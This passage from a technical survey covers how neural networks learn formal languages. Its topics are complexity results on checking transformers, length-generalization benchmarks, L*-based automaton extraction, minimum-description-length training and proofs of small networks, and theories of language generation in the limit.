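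| Any of a broad class, but only strings of up to n symbols | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |

Sälzer and colleagues proved the results in the first, third and last rows. The result for two layers is a 2026 theorem. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites it and describes the case of a single softmax layer as open. Yang and colleagues proved undecidability for C-RASP at depth two, which is an even stronger result because C-RASP is more restricted than these transformers.

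Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers whose attention heads each pick a single position. Deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it needs an exponential amount of memory and, under standard assumptions, takes doubly exponential time. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can check a very large counter. For example, a transformer can check strings that begin 0000a#0001b#0010a# and continue until the four digits reach 1111. At each # sign, it attends to the previous # sign and checks that the number has increased by one since then. It accepts only strings with all 16 blocks, which have 96 symbols. Each additional digit doubles the number of blocks but adds only a little to the size of the transformer.

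Bergsträßer and colleagues go further by letting the blocks represent the tape of a Turing machine, with one row of blocks for each step of its run. The machine counts through all binary numbers with 2^n digits. A transformer whose size is polynomial in n can check the whole run, and the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 8 this is more than 10^77 symbols, so anyone testing the transformer would see it reject every string they tried.

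It's unclear how much this matters for the transformers people use, which have softmax attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers can describe languages at fixed precision, and whether training ever finds networks with such counters.

If one only cares about strings up to a certain length, emptiness is decidable for any transformer that a computer can run, because one could try every string. The problem is NP-complete when its difficulty is measured against the length limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete when it is measured against the number of digits in the limit. A limit of a million has only seven digits, but reading a string of that length takes a million steps. Even very small transformers are difficult to check. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* covers transformers with two layers, one attention head in each,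 and no other processing layers. For these, certifying that no string of a given length from a regular language leads to a certain output is co-NP-complete, so probably no algorithm does it quickly in every case.

Despite these worst-case results, researchers have proved some small networks correct on all inputs.

### What tests on longer strings have found

Most researchers train a network on short strings and test it on longer ones. Lan and colleagues compared such experiments and found that they differed in the amount of data, the lengths tested and the definition of success. The table shows some of the results they collected, which come from Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2001), Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov (2015), Gail Weiss and colleagues (2018), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2019), Nadine El-Naggar and colleagues (2022), and earlier work by Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), who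 trained their networks by the minimum description length (MDL) principle. An LSTM is a recurrent network with additional memory cells. The numbers in the table are string lengths for brackets and values of n for the other languages.

| Language | Study | Network | Trained up to | Passed up to | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | Gers and Schmidhuber | LSTM | 30 | 1,000 | threshold for each symbol |
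| a^n b^n | Joulin and Mikolov | recurrent, with a stack | 19 | 60 | predictable symbols |
| a^n b^n | Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | 100 | 256 | accept/reject classifier |
| a^n b^n | Lan, Geyer and colleagues | recurrent, trained with MDL | 22 | all n | predictable symbols |
| a^n b^n c^n | Gers and Schmidhuber | LSTM | 40 | 500 | threshold for each symbol |
| a^n b^n c^n | Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | 50 | 100 | accept/reject classifier |
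| One kind of bracket | Suzgun and colleagues | LSTM | 50 | 100 | threshold for each symbol |
| One kind of bracket | El-Naggar and colleagues | simple recurrent | 50 | 1,000 | threshold for each symbol |

The entry "all n" is based on an analysis of the network, not on a test. Some of the other limits are where testing stopped, and others are where the network failed. For instance, the LSTMs of Weiss and colleagues began to accept strings outside the language at n = 256 for a^n b^n and at n = 100 for a^n b^n c^n.

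Balanced brackets are the clearest case of an apparent success that tests on longer strings contradicted. Suzgun and colleagues tested LSTMs on strings of up to 100 symbols and concluded that they had learned the language. When El-Naggar and colleagues tried longer strings, LSTMs made wrong predictions at lengths below 1,000. LSTMs can in principle count well enough for this task. Rounding cannot explain the errors, because networks often start to fail at counts in the low hundreds, which even 16-bit numbers can represent.

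Later work by El-Naggar and colleagues found a more likely cause in a simpler kind of recurrent network. Training minimizes a measure of error called a loss function, and the weights that count correctly are not an optimum of the usual loss functions. Even a training method that minimized these functions perfectly would therefore move away from the correct solution. These experiments are a few years old and mostly involve networks with few weights, but the lesson about the end point of a test applies to any architecture.

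### The BLISS index

Lan and colleagues proposed a shared measure, the BLISS index (Benchmark for Language Induction from Small Sets), which is higher for networks that generalize further from less data. Given a base size, such as 1,000 strings, and a factor b, the network trains on 1,000/b random strings from the language. It is then tested on the next 1,000 · b strings in order of length, starting after the longest training string. The index is the largest b for which the network passes on the whole test set.

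For an index of 4, a network trains on 250 strings and must pass a test on the next 4,000. If the longest training string of a^n b^n is a^20 b^20, the test runs from a^21 b^21 to a^4020 b^4020.

Lan and colleagues tested four kinds of recurrent network on six languages. With an error margin of 0.5%, all four kinds reached an index of 10 on a^n b^n after training on only 100 strings. With no errors allowed, the LSTM and an LSTM with a stack fell below 1, and a network with a more flexible memory fell to 1. Only the network trained with MDL stayed at 10. Of the 24 combinations of network and language, 12 had an index of at least 1 with the margin and only 4 without it. In most of the combinations that reached 1 only with the margin, the network probably resembled the model that always predicts b, in that it predicted the surface pattern well but was wrong about where strings end.

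The best MDL network for a^n b^n has a single hidden unit that serves as a counter. It made no mistakes up to n = 35,000, where Lan and colleagues stopped because the runs took too long. But MDL training failed on a^n b^n c^n and on strings with two kinds of bracket, perhaps because it relies on an evolutionary search that can miss the best network.

The same index can mean very different things for different languages. Since a^n b^n has only one string for each n, 4,000 test strings include strings far longer than any in the training data. But there are 58,786 balanced strings with eleven pairs of one kind of bracket. If the longest training string has ten pairs, the next 2,000 strings have at most eleven, so an index of 2 shows only that the network handles strings at most one pair longer than the longest in training.

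Lan and colleagues admit the more basic limitation that the index can't identify a network that is right on every string. For such a network, it measures only how few examples training needed. They point out that no score based on finitely many tests can identify such a network, and that the alternative is to analyse the network itself.

### Tests of transformers

Butoi and colleagues used their classifiers to build a benchmark of 18 languages called FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition). They trained transformers, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, each with about 64,000 weights, on 10,000 labelled strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs for some of the languages, using whichever of four training objectives did best. Guessing would score about 50%.

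| Language | Transformer | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that begin with 1 | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| More 1s than 0s | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Odd number of 1s | 56% | 71% | 90% |
| Two kinds of bracket, at most three deep | 70% | 95% | 91% |
| Correct sums modulo 5, with products | 69% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct binary additions | 64% | 74% | 74% |

In a second set of experiments, Butoi and colleagues used somewhat longer strings to decide when to stop training and kept the best of 40 runs. The recurrent networks then reached 92% on binary addition. All their remaining errors came from accepting well-formed additions with a wrong result, so they had learned the format of an addition but not how to add reliably. On two other languages, the transformer also had the most trouble with strings only one or two edits away from a correct one. A test with only random negative examples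 would have missed most of these errors.

Asking networks to classify strings instead of producing answers can reverse the ranking of architectures. Butoi and colleagues compare their results with those of Grégoire Delétang and colleagues (2023), whose networks had to output the answer to a task, such as whether the pairs 01 and 10 occur an even number of times in total. Recurrent networks excelled at producing the answer and transformers struggled, but transformers did better when the networks had to classify strings. The networks in the two experiments also differed in some details, which may explain part of the reversal.

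Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson ran a broader test in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026). They trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task they tried 27 designs, combining three network sizes with nine ways of representing positions, and trained each design five times. A task counted as solved if at least one of the 135 networks scored 90% or more at every size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. For balanced yes-or-no questions, a score of 90% means that 95% of answers are correct.

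Even by this lenient standard, transformers solved only some of the tasks. They learned to determine whether a string has more 1s than 0s, but not whether the number of 1s is odd. In a separate experiment on the odd-or-even task with strings of exactly eight bits, they got only 50 to 59% of even the training examples right. There are only 256 such strings, and a transformer of this size could surely store the answer for each, so the failure must come from how training searches for weights.

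Only one of the 135 networks succeeded on brackets of one kind with unlimited nesting. None succeeded on brackets with limited nesting, although short C-RASP programs define both languages. C-RASP was still the best of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared, with correct predictions about longer inputs for 13 of 16 tasks. Two of its three errors were on the languages with limited nesting, one with a single kind of bracket and one with two. The third was on a task in which the network has to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and output whatever followed it. C-RASP cannot express this task, but some of the transformers learned it and generalized to longer inputs. With so few tasks, a single network could change the count. If the one that succeeded on unlimited nesting had failed, C-RASP would have been right about only 12.

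Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five large language models, with a description and three solved examples in the prompt. When the models had to answer immediately, they reliably handled inputs of size 128 only for very simple questions, such as whether all bits are 1 or whether a list of connections contains a particular one. They failed to tell whether a long string had more 1s than 0s, which much smaller transformers had learned. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved most of the tasks at this size. So for a language model, the language being tested also depends on the prompt and the amount of reasoning. GPT-5 still failed on brackets, but Altabaa and colleagues think this was probably because the answer format required it to list all possible next symbols at every position instead of just saying whether the string was balanced.

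## Extracting automata from networks and proving networks correct

Testing a network on finitely many strings doesn't show what it does with all the others. To learn more, some researchers extract an automaton that behaves like the network, because algorithms can compare automata exactly. Others use the network's weights to prove that it is correct on every input.

### How L* learns an automaton

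In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a DFA by asking a teacher questions instead of waiting for examples. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a given DFA accepts exactly the language. If it doesn't, the teacher has to return a counterexample, a string that the DFA gets wrong.

L* keeps the answers in a table with a row for each beginning it has tried and a column for each ending. Each cell records whether the beginning followed by the ending is a string in the language. Like the state-merging learner for DFAs, L* treats two beginnings as leading to the same state until some ending makes their rows differ.

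Angluin's own example is the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, ran the algorithm on it and got two counterexamples, bb and bab:

1. With only the empty ending, there are two different rows, because ε is in the language and a is not. L* proposes a DFA with two states. It rejects bb, so the teacher returns bb.
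2. L* adds b and bb as beginnings. So far a and b have the same row, but aa is in the language and ba is not, so L* adds the ending a to separate them. The new DFA has three states. It accepts bab, so the teacher returns bab.
3. L* adds ba and bab. Now b and ba have the same row, but bb is in the language and bab is not, so L* adds the ending b. This gives four different rows and a DFA with four states, which is correct.

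| Beginning | With ending ε | With ending a | With ending b | Meaning of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | in | out | out | both numbers even |
| a | out | in | out | only the number of a's odd |
| b | out | out | in | only the number of b's odd |
| ba | out | out | out | both numbers odd |

Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, and the table never has more distinct rows than the smallest correct DFA has states. If that DFA has n states, L* therefore needs at most n equivalence queries. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, but L* avoids this problem because it can query the strings it needs to tell states apart.

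The equivalence query also gives L* a signal that it has finished, which Gold's learner lacks. Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in the proof-checking language Lean and proved that, if the target language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* always stops and its DFA is never larger than the smallest correct one. But the DFA is only guaranteed to be correct if the teacher never confirms a wrong one.

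### Using a network as the teacher

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav applied L* to recurrent networks in 2018, with the trained network as the teacher. A membership query is easy to answer by running the network on the string and seeing whether it accepts. But the network cannot answer an equivalence query. Fica and Otop point out in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) that the same problem arises when engineers use L* to model existing software. No algorithm can always tell whether a program and an automaton are equivalent, so in practice engineers approximate the answer.

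Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav divided the network's internal values into finitely many regions, treated each region as a state, and compared the resulting automaton with the DFA that L* proposed. Their method requires access to those values and an architecture that carries a state from one symbol to the next, which a transformer doesn't do in the same way.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that if we can only run a network, checking that it is correct takes, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs, because the network may be wrong about the one string we didn't try. There are more than two billion strings of a's and b's with up to 30 symbols.

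The usual substitute is to draw random strings and accept the DFA if it agrees with the network on all of them. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use a rule for the number of samples that goes back to Angluin. Let r be the tolerable error rate, d the tolerable probability of failure, and i the number of the equivalence query. The sample size is then

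n = (1/r) · (ln(1/d) + i · ln 2)

If the DFA disagrees with the network on more than a share r of the strings, the probability that n random strings all miss the disagreement is below e^(−rn). For the i-th equivalence query, n is chosen to make this bound at most d/2^i. Since d/2, d/4, d/8 and so on never add up to more than d, the total risk of accepting such a DFA stays below d however many queries L* makes. With r = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first query needs 369 strings and the tenth needs 993. The first ten need 6,813 in total, which a computer can test quickly.

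This is a PAC guarantee, so it covers only the distribution the experimenter sampled. With a probability of at least 95%, the final DFA agrees with the network on at least 99% of strings from that distribution, but even that much agreement can be nearly worthless. Suppose a network has learned a^n b^n perfectly and we sample random strings of 20 symbols. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings is in the language, so a DFA that accepts only ε and ab would pass all 993 tests more than 99.9% of the time.

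An extracted DFA is still useful for finding errors. One can compare it exactly with a DFA for the target language, and if the two differ, the comparison produces a string on which they disagree. Running the network on this string shows whether the network or the extraction is wrong. But if the two DFAs are equivalent, the evidence that the extracted DFA matches the network still comes from the sample.

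### What a bound on the number of states would add

Sampling becomes unnecessary if we know the maximum number of states. When the table L* builds has n different rows, only one DFA with n states can fit it. So if we know that four states are enough, L* can stop as soon as its table has four different rows. Mascherbauer and Aichernig used this to confirm the result of their run, in which the teacher had only tested random words.

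If there are still fewer rows than the maximum, a finite set of tests can show whether there is an error. Tsun Chow described such a set in 1978. Each test string has a beginning that leads to a known state or follows one transition from it, a middle part with at most as many symbols as there may be undiscovered states, and an ending that tells known states apart. For the three-state DFA in the example and a maximum of four states, there are at most 7 · 3 · 2 = 42 strings, and one of them, abb, reveals the error. But with a two-letter alphabet, each additional state allowed roughly doubles the number of middle parts. For a DFA with ten states and a maximum of 20, Chow's method needs up to 386,883 strings.

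The precision of a recurrent network's numbers limits how many states it can have, but just eight values allow 10^77 states, and the number of tests needed would have more than 10^76 digits. A useful bound would have to come from knowing what the network learned in training, which the extraction was supposed to find out.

Fica and Otop reduce the number of queries differently, by giving the learner rules about which strings are interchangeable. In the example, the learner can delete aa or bb anywhere and replace ba with ab. The two-state DFA breaks the last rule because it accepts ba and rejects ab, so L* can find a counterexample with one membership query. The three rules also reduce every string to ε, a, b or ab, so four states are enough.

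This works well for a communication protocol if its designers know, for example, that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once. It is much riskier with a trained network. We know that the target language ignores aa, but part of our aim is to find out whether the network does too. Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the language.

### A perfect grammar from a faulty network

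No DFA can describe balanced brackets, so da Silva and Yovine extract visibly pushdown grammars. In these grammars, each symbol determines whether the machine reading it adds to its stack, removes something from the stack or leaves the stack alone. The method da Silva and Yovine use builds on one that Benoît Barbot and colleagues published in 2021 for recurrent networks. The original method searches the network's internal states for counterexamples. They replace this search with random sampling, which makes the method usable for transformers.

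Barbot's learner queries the network only on well-formed strings, in which every opening symbol has a partner, and enters "no" in its table for all others. Da Silva and Yovine applied it to a transformer that a student, Matías Molinolo De Ferrari, had trained on one kind of bracket. After 136 membership queries, the method produced a two-rule grammar that describes the balanced brackets exactly.

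The transformer in fact accepted many ill-formed strings. da Silva and Yovine also ran it on 78 of the ill-formed strings for which the learner had entered "no", and it accepted 33. They then let the learner use the transformer's actual outputs. The learner tried 12,001 ill-formed strings, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. The learner chose these strings itself, so the figures don't give an error rate for ill-formed strings in general. But on 15 languages for which the original assumption is true, the same check tried 24,228 ill-formed strings, and the target accepted none of them.

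The sampling guarantee did not help here because it compared the grammar with the learner's version of the network, in which every ill-formed string already counted as rejected.

Extraction can also keep a network's probabilities. A weighted automaton computes a number for each string from the numbers on its transitions. To find one, Agarwal and colleagues fill a table like that of L* with the network's numerical outputs. A weighted automaton with d states can reproduce these outputs exactly if the full infinite table has rank d, meaning that all its rows are combinations of d of them. The researchers can fill only a finite part of the table, covering all beginnings and endings up to some length. With two symbols and a maximum length of ten, this part already has about 4.2 million cells.

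Agarwal and colleagues present this as a step towards verifying large language models, but their theorem covers a transformer with one layer and no information about positions. Such a transformer's output depends only on the last symbol and on how often each symbol occurs, so it cannot distinguish aabb from abab and cannot learn even a^n b^n.

### Proving a network correct unit by unit

A proof about a network's weights doesn't require a sample. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved several networks correct by working out the value of every unit, where a unit is a node that computes one number from the numbers it receives. This was feasible because they had trained the networks to be small. Their MDL objective includes the length of a network's description, which increases with every unit and connection. Weights are written as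 fractions, so 1/10 adds less to the length than 1,117/50,000.

This objective changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient training can't be used. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It kept 125,000 networks at a time, randomly changing the better ones and discarding the worse ones, for up to 25,000 generations. From 500 strings with n up to 22, the search found a one-counter network for a^n b^n. The table gives the network's values after each symbol of a string with n ≥ 1. To get probabilities, the network treats negative scores as zero and divides the others by their sum.

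| Last symbol read | Counter | Score for a | Score for b | Score for end marker | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a with probability 0.7, b with 0.3 |
| k-th b, with k < n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| n-th b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end marker |

The four rows cover every position in every such string, and the arithmetic is the same for every n, so the network's probabilities are correct to within one in a million for strings of any length. The end marker always has the same tiny score, which only matters after the last b, when no other score is positive.

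After aab, the network still gives the end marker a probability of about three in ten million, so aab belongs to the network's language unless the acceptance threshold is higher. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic.

Another of these networks adds two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from the right. One unit adds the two digits and the carry, and a second halves this sum and rounds down to get the new carry. The output digit is the sum minus twice the new carry. For example, if both digits and the carry are 1, the sum is 3, the new carry is 1 and the output digit is 1. If the carry is correct at one position, it is correct at the next, so the network correctly adds numbers of any length.

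Lan and colleagues could prove less for strings with only one kind of bracket. The network never closes a bracket that isn't open and never ends a string while a bracket is open, so it has the right language. But its probabilities are wrong for deep nesting. With ten brackets open, for example, it gives another opening bracket a probability of 11%, whereas the source always uses 30%.

These proofs are short because a person can see what each unit does. The networks in Butoi and colleagues' benchmark have about 64,000 weights each, and nobody could set up such a table for them without first discovering some simpler structure. Small networks are also hard to find. With two kinds of bracket, the genetic algorithm ended at a network whose total description length was 148,497 bits. It failed to find a correct network that scores better on the same objective, since the one Lan and colleagues had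 built by hand needs only 147,804 bits.

### Training that starts from a perfect network

Ordinary training fails for a different reason in simple recurrent networks. El-Naggar and colleagues found that the training objective itself favours weights that count wrongly. The same could be true of LSTMs. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, 2024) built an LSTM with three memory cells that gives the right probabilities for a^n b^n at every n. They also trained LSTMs of the same shape with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best of these was trained on strings up to n = 21 and was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

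Both networks fitted the training data almost equally well, so the choice between them depends on regularization, a penalty added to the loss to discourage overfitting. L1 regularization adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. The hand-built network needs some weights of 127 or more to keep its counter exact. With L2 at full strength, the lowest loss Lan, Chemla and Katzir found near it was about 372,000, compared with 420 near the trained network. With minimum description length (MDL), the lowest loss was smaller near the hand-built network (3,920) than near the trained one (5,880), because a large whole number takes few bits to write down. They explored only two random directions around each network, so better or worse networks may lie elsewhere.

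In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended this to six languages. They started each search with a network that already gave the right probabilities and checked whether optimizing the objective preserved it. The languages were a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n, the two bracket languages, nested additions such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and a toy English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs chase dogs".

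In the main experiment, a genetic algorithm could change both the weights and the structure of the network. Abudy and colleagues compared MDL with L1, L2 and no regularization, and capped the unregularized networks at three times the size of the perfect one. The table shows the percentage gap between the number of bits the final network needed to encode a test set and the theoretical optimum. A dagger marks networks that gave zero probability to at least one string in the language.

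| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1 | 0.2† | 11.4† | 13.0† |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2† | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5† | 10.7† | 15.1† |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1† | 21.3† | 12.5† |
| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0† | 1.4† | 7.0† |
| Toy English | 2.0† | 12.6† | 21.0† | 39.4† |

MDL did best on every language, but it did not always keep the perfect network. For a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and one kind of bracket, MDL left the starting network nearly unchanged, as expected, because that network had itself come from an MDL search. The other three networks were hand-built, and MDL replaced all of them with smaller networks that had slightly different probabilities. A network with exactly the right probabilities would score zero, so even the score of −0.4% is a departure. The toy English network shrank from 870 bits to 414 and could no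 longer produce some of the grammatical sentences.

With two kinds of bracket, this happened because the final network's shorter description outweighed its worse fit. It takes 327 bits to describe, while the smallest network Abudy and colleagues found that fits the training data as well as the hand-built one takes 490. The wrong network saves 163 bits of description and needs only 8.75 more bits to encode the data. If that 8.75-bit difference grew in proportion to the data, the 490-bit network would become the better choice with about 19 times as many strings. MDL can therefore select a wrong hypothesis on any particular sample even if it would select the right one in the limit.

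When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights, MDL stayed within 0.1% of the optimum on five languages and within 0.8% on toy English. L2 regularization was up to 39.3% worse than the optimum, and no regularization was up to 38.4% worse. On a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n, however, all four methods stayed within 0.2% of the optimum.

Abudy and colleagues also tried gradient training on three of the languages. The gap grew from 0.1% to at most 0.5% for a^n b^n, from 0.0% to at most 2.1% for a^n b^n c^n, and from 0.8% to at most 5.0% for one kind of bracket. The largest increases came from L1 and L2 with a higher penalty than usual. They could not run MDL with gradient training, so their claim that MDL succeeds regardless of the training algorithm goes beyond what they tested.

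### What the gaps say about training objectives

A perfect network is almost never a minimum of the plain training loss on a finite sample, so minimizing that loss moves the network away from it. Suppose the source continues with another *a* 70% of the time, but the sample does so 72% of the time. Changing the network's probability from 0.70 to 0.72 then lowers the loss. The changed network may still count perfectly, so a gap in bits between it and the perfect network doesn't show that it no longer captures the language.

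The L1 network for a^n b^n has a gap of only 0.2%, but it assigns zero probability to at least one string of the language. Such errors are better evidence against an objective than the percentages are. When the structure could change, they occurred in 16 of the 18 searches without MDL and in one of the six with it. None occurred with gradient training. Abudy and colleagues report only one random seed for each combination. Their test sets for brackets also stop at ten symbols, so a network that fails on deep nesting could still get a good score.

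Together, these experiments are good evidence that penalizing large weights is the wrong way to favour simple rules, at least for networks that have to count. They are weaker evidence that MDL would make networks learn the exact language, because that also depends on having enough data and on a search that finds the best network.

### Whether this carries over to large models

Abudy and colleagues suggest that MDL could help transformers too, but did not test this. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) took up the question in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Shaw and colleagues constructed a transformer that can run any program within given limits on time and memory, with the program stored in a few adjustable input vectors. They defined a description length for transformers that exceeds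 the length of the shortest such program by at most a constant. As the limits grow, the network that minimizes this description length compresses any data set as well as any other method of this kind, again up to a constant.

This is another guarantee in the limit, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the constant becomes negligible only for sufficiently complex data. They also found a smooth version of the objective that gradient training can use. On an algorithmic task, this version gave a better score to a hand-built solution that generalizes well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find such a solution. So a better objective didn't solve the search problem for transformers, just as it hadn't for small recurrent networks on strings with two kinds of bracket.

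Sampling accidents probably matter less for large language models than in these experiments, because the training data are vast and most of them are used only a few times. A penalty on description length would therefore make less difference to common patterns, though it might still matter for rules that appear mainly in rare, long inputs. This is a guess, because nobody has trained a large model this way.

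AI coding agents may make proofs for larger networks easier to write. Mascherbauer and Aichernig had one write some of their proofs about L*, including those of the final correctness theorems, and Lean checked every step. Such an agent could work through far more units than a person would. But it would still need an exact definition of correct behaviour and a network that meets that definition on inputs of every length, and few networks trained with gradients seem to do so.

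## Generation in the limit as a weaker criterion

Most people who use a language model don't need a description of the language it has learned, only new strings that belong to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, turned this weaker demand into a criterion. They keep Gold's setting of learning from a text, but after each example the learner outputs a string instead of a grammar. It generates in the limit if, after some finite time, every string it outputs belongs to the target language and has not yet appeared in the text. With C for the class, K for the target and t for a text:

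∃M ∀K ∈ C ∀t ∃n₀ ∀n ≥ n₀: M(t₁, …, tₙ) ∈ K and M(t₁, …, tₙ) ∉ {t₁, …, tₙ}

All the languages must be infinite, because the learner would run out of new strings in a finite one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm meets this criterion for every countable list of languages, provided it can test whether a given string belongs to the i-th language. The infinite regular languages form such a list, and so do the infinite context-free languages, although no learner can identify either class from text.

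### How the algorithm works

The obvious method is to generate from the first language on the list that contains all the examples. Like enumeration from text, it can get stuck on a language that strictly contains the target.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language consistent if it contains all the examples so far, and critical if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent language that precedes it on the list. After the n-th example, the learner does the following:

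1. It takes the first n languages on the list and finds the critical ones.
2. It picks the last of these.
3. It outputs the first string of that language that is not among the examples.

This works because every language listed before the target either contains the whole target or lacks at least one of its strings. Once a missing string for each of the finitely many languages that lack one has appeared, every consistent language before the target contains it, so the target is critical from then on. Any critical language later on the list must be a subset of the target, because the target is consistent and precedes it. The last critical language is therefore either the target or a subset of it, and the output is correct in both cases.

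The first step requires testing whether one language contains another, which no algorithm can always do even for deterministic context-free grammars. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this test by comparing the languages only on the first m strings over the alphabet. The learner picks the last language that looks critical on these strings and searches them for a new string in that language. If it finds none, it raises m by one and tries again. Raising m can only disqualify languages, so the choice changes at most n − 1 times and the search ends. The chosen language may contain strings outside the target, but once n is large enough, its strings among the first m all belong to the target, so the output does too.

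### A run on an unidentifiable class

Consider strings that consist of some a's followed by some b's, where either number may be zero. Let the list begin with the language of all such strings, followed by those with no a's, those with at most one a, those with at most two, and so on. The bounded languages form a growing chain whose union is the first language, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify the whole class from text. Here is the start of a run, with the small change that the learner never repeats an output:

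| Example | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|
| b | no limit on a's | ε |
| ab | no limit on a's | a |
| bb | at most one a | abb |
| aab | at most two a's | aa |
| bbb | at most two a's | aabb |

If the target is the language with at most two a's, the learner has now found it and keeps that guess. If the target allows any number of a's, the learner moves to a larger language whenever the text contains a longer run of a's than before. Its guesses may be too small nearly all the time, but every string it outputs is correct.

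Any class of languages that have grammars can be listed, but the class of all infinite languages cannot, and no learner can generate from it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, determined exactly which classes allow generation, with a proof checked in Lean. Each language in the class must have a witness, a finite set of its own strings. The witnesses must be chosen so that, for every finite sample, the languages that contain the sample and whose full witnesses appear in it have infinitely many strings in common. A witness only has to ensure that the learner has something safe to output, whereas a tell-tale has to exclude smaller languages.

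### How much of the language the learner covers

In the example, a learner could also succeed by ignoring the text and outputting only new strings of b's, since these belong to every language on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can also become very narrow. The language without a limit on a's contains 501,501 strings of up to 1,000 symbols. When the algorithm generates from the language with at most two a's, it can produce only 3,000 of them, and this share tends to zero as the maximum length increases.

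Researchers have therefore required breadth as well. In their definition, the learner offers a set of strings after each example, and the set has exact breadth if it contains all the strings of the target language that have not yet appeared, and no others. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner that produces strings one symbol at a time, as language models do, can achieve this only for identifiable classes. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas 2024) then extended the result to all learners. Exact breadth is so demanding because the set and the examples together make up the target language, so the learner has in effect identified it.

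Approximate breadth allows the set to omit finitely many strings. It requires each language in the class to have a finite subset with a weaker property than a tell-tale. Any other language in the class that contains this subset and lies strictly inside the first language may omit only finitely many of the first language's strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found that the same condition determines whether "exhaustive" generation is possible. In exhaustive generation, the text may stop at some point, and the learner's outputs must then fill in the rest of the language.

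This relaxation helps with the class that contains the language of all non-empty strings of a's and, for each length, the language that lacks only the string of that length. No learner can identify this class, but a learner can offer all strings longer than the number of examples so far. It then eventually excludes the missing string and always omits only finitely many others. The relaxation does not help with the class in the table, because any finite set of strings from the language without a limit also lies in a bounded language, which omits infinitely many of the unlimited language's strings. The languages in the table are all regular, so approximate breadth is also impossible for the regular languages.

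In the successful case, the learner's set changes with every example. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the set must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is possible only for identifiable classes. A developer who stops training and releases a fixed model needs a set that no longer changes, so the relaxation helps little in that case.

### Density

Density is a less strict measure because it counts every string the learner outputs over the whole run. When the target's strings are listed in a fixed order, the learner eventually outputs some fraction of the first n. The lower density is the limit inferior of this fraction as n grows.

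For the original algorithm, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* reports instances in which even the upper limit is zero. Coverage can shrink, for example, when each language consists of a finite set of strings of a's plus all strings of a's whose length is a multiple of some power of two, and the target contains all strings of a's. If the languages are listed in a suitable order, the teacher can repeat old examples while the algorithm moves to sparser and sparser languages that still contain them, until it outputs only strings whose length is a multiple of 1,048,576.

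*Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that a better algorithm can guarantee some positive density for every countable list. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives 1/2 as the best possible guarantee. Even a learner that knows the target can't guarantee more, because the teacher can present about half the strings first.

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) prove in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* that the guarantee rises from 1/2 to 1 if some fixed share of the outputs, however small, need not be new. The missing half therefore comes from the ban on repeating examples. This result is consistent with those on exact breadth, because the learner never has to hold the complete language at any one time.

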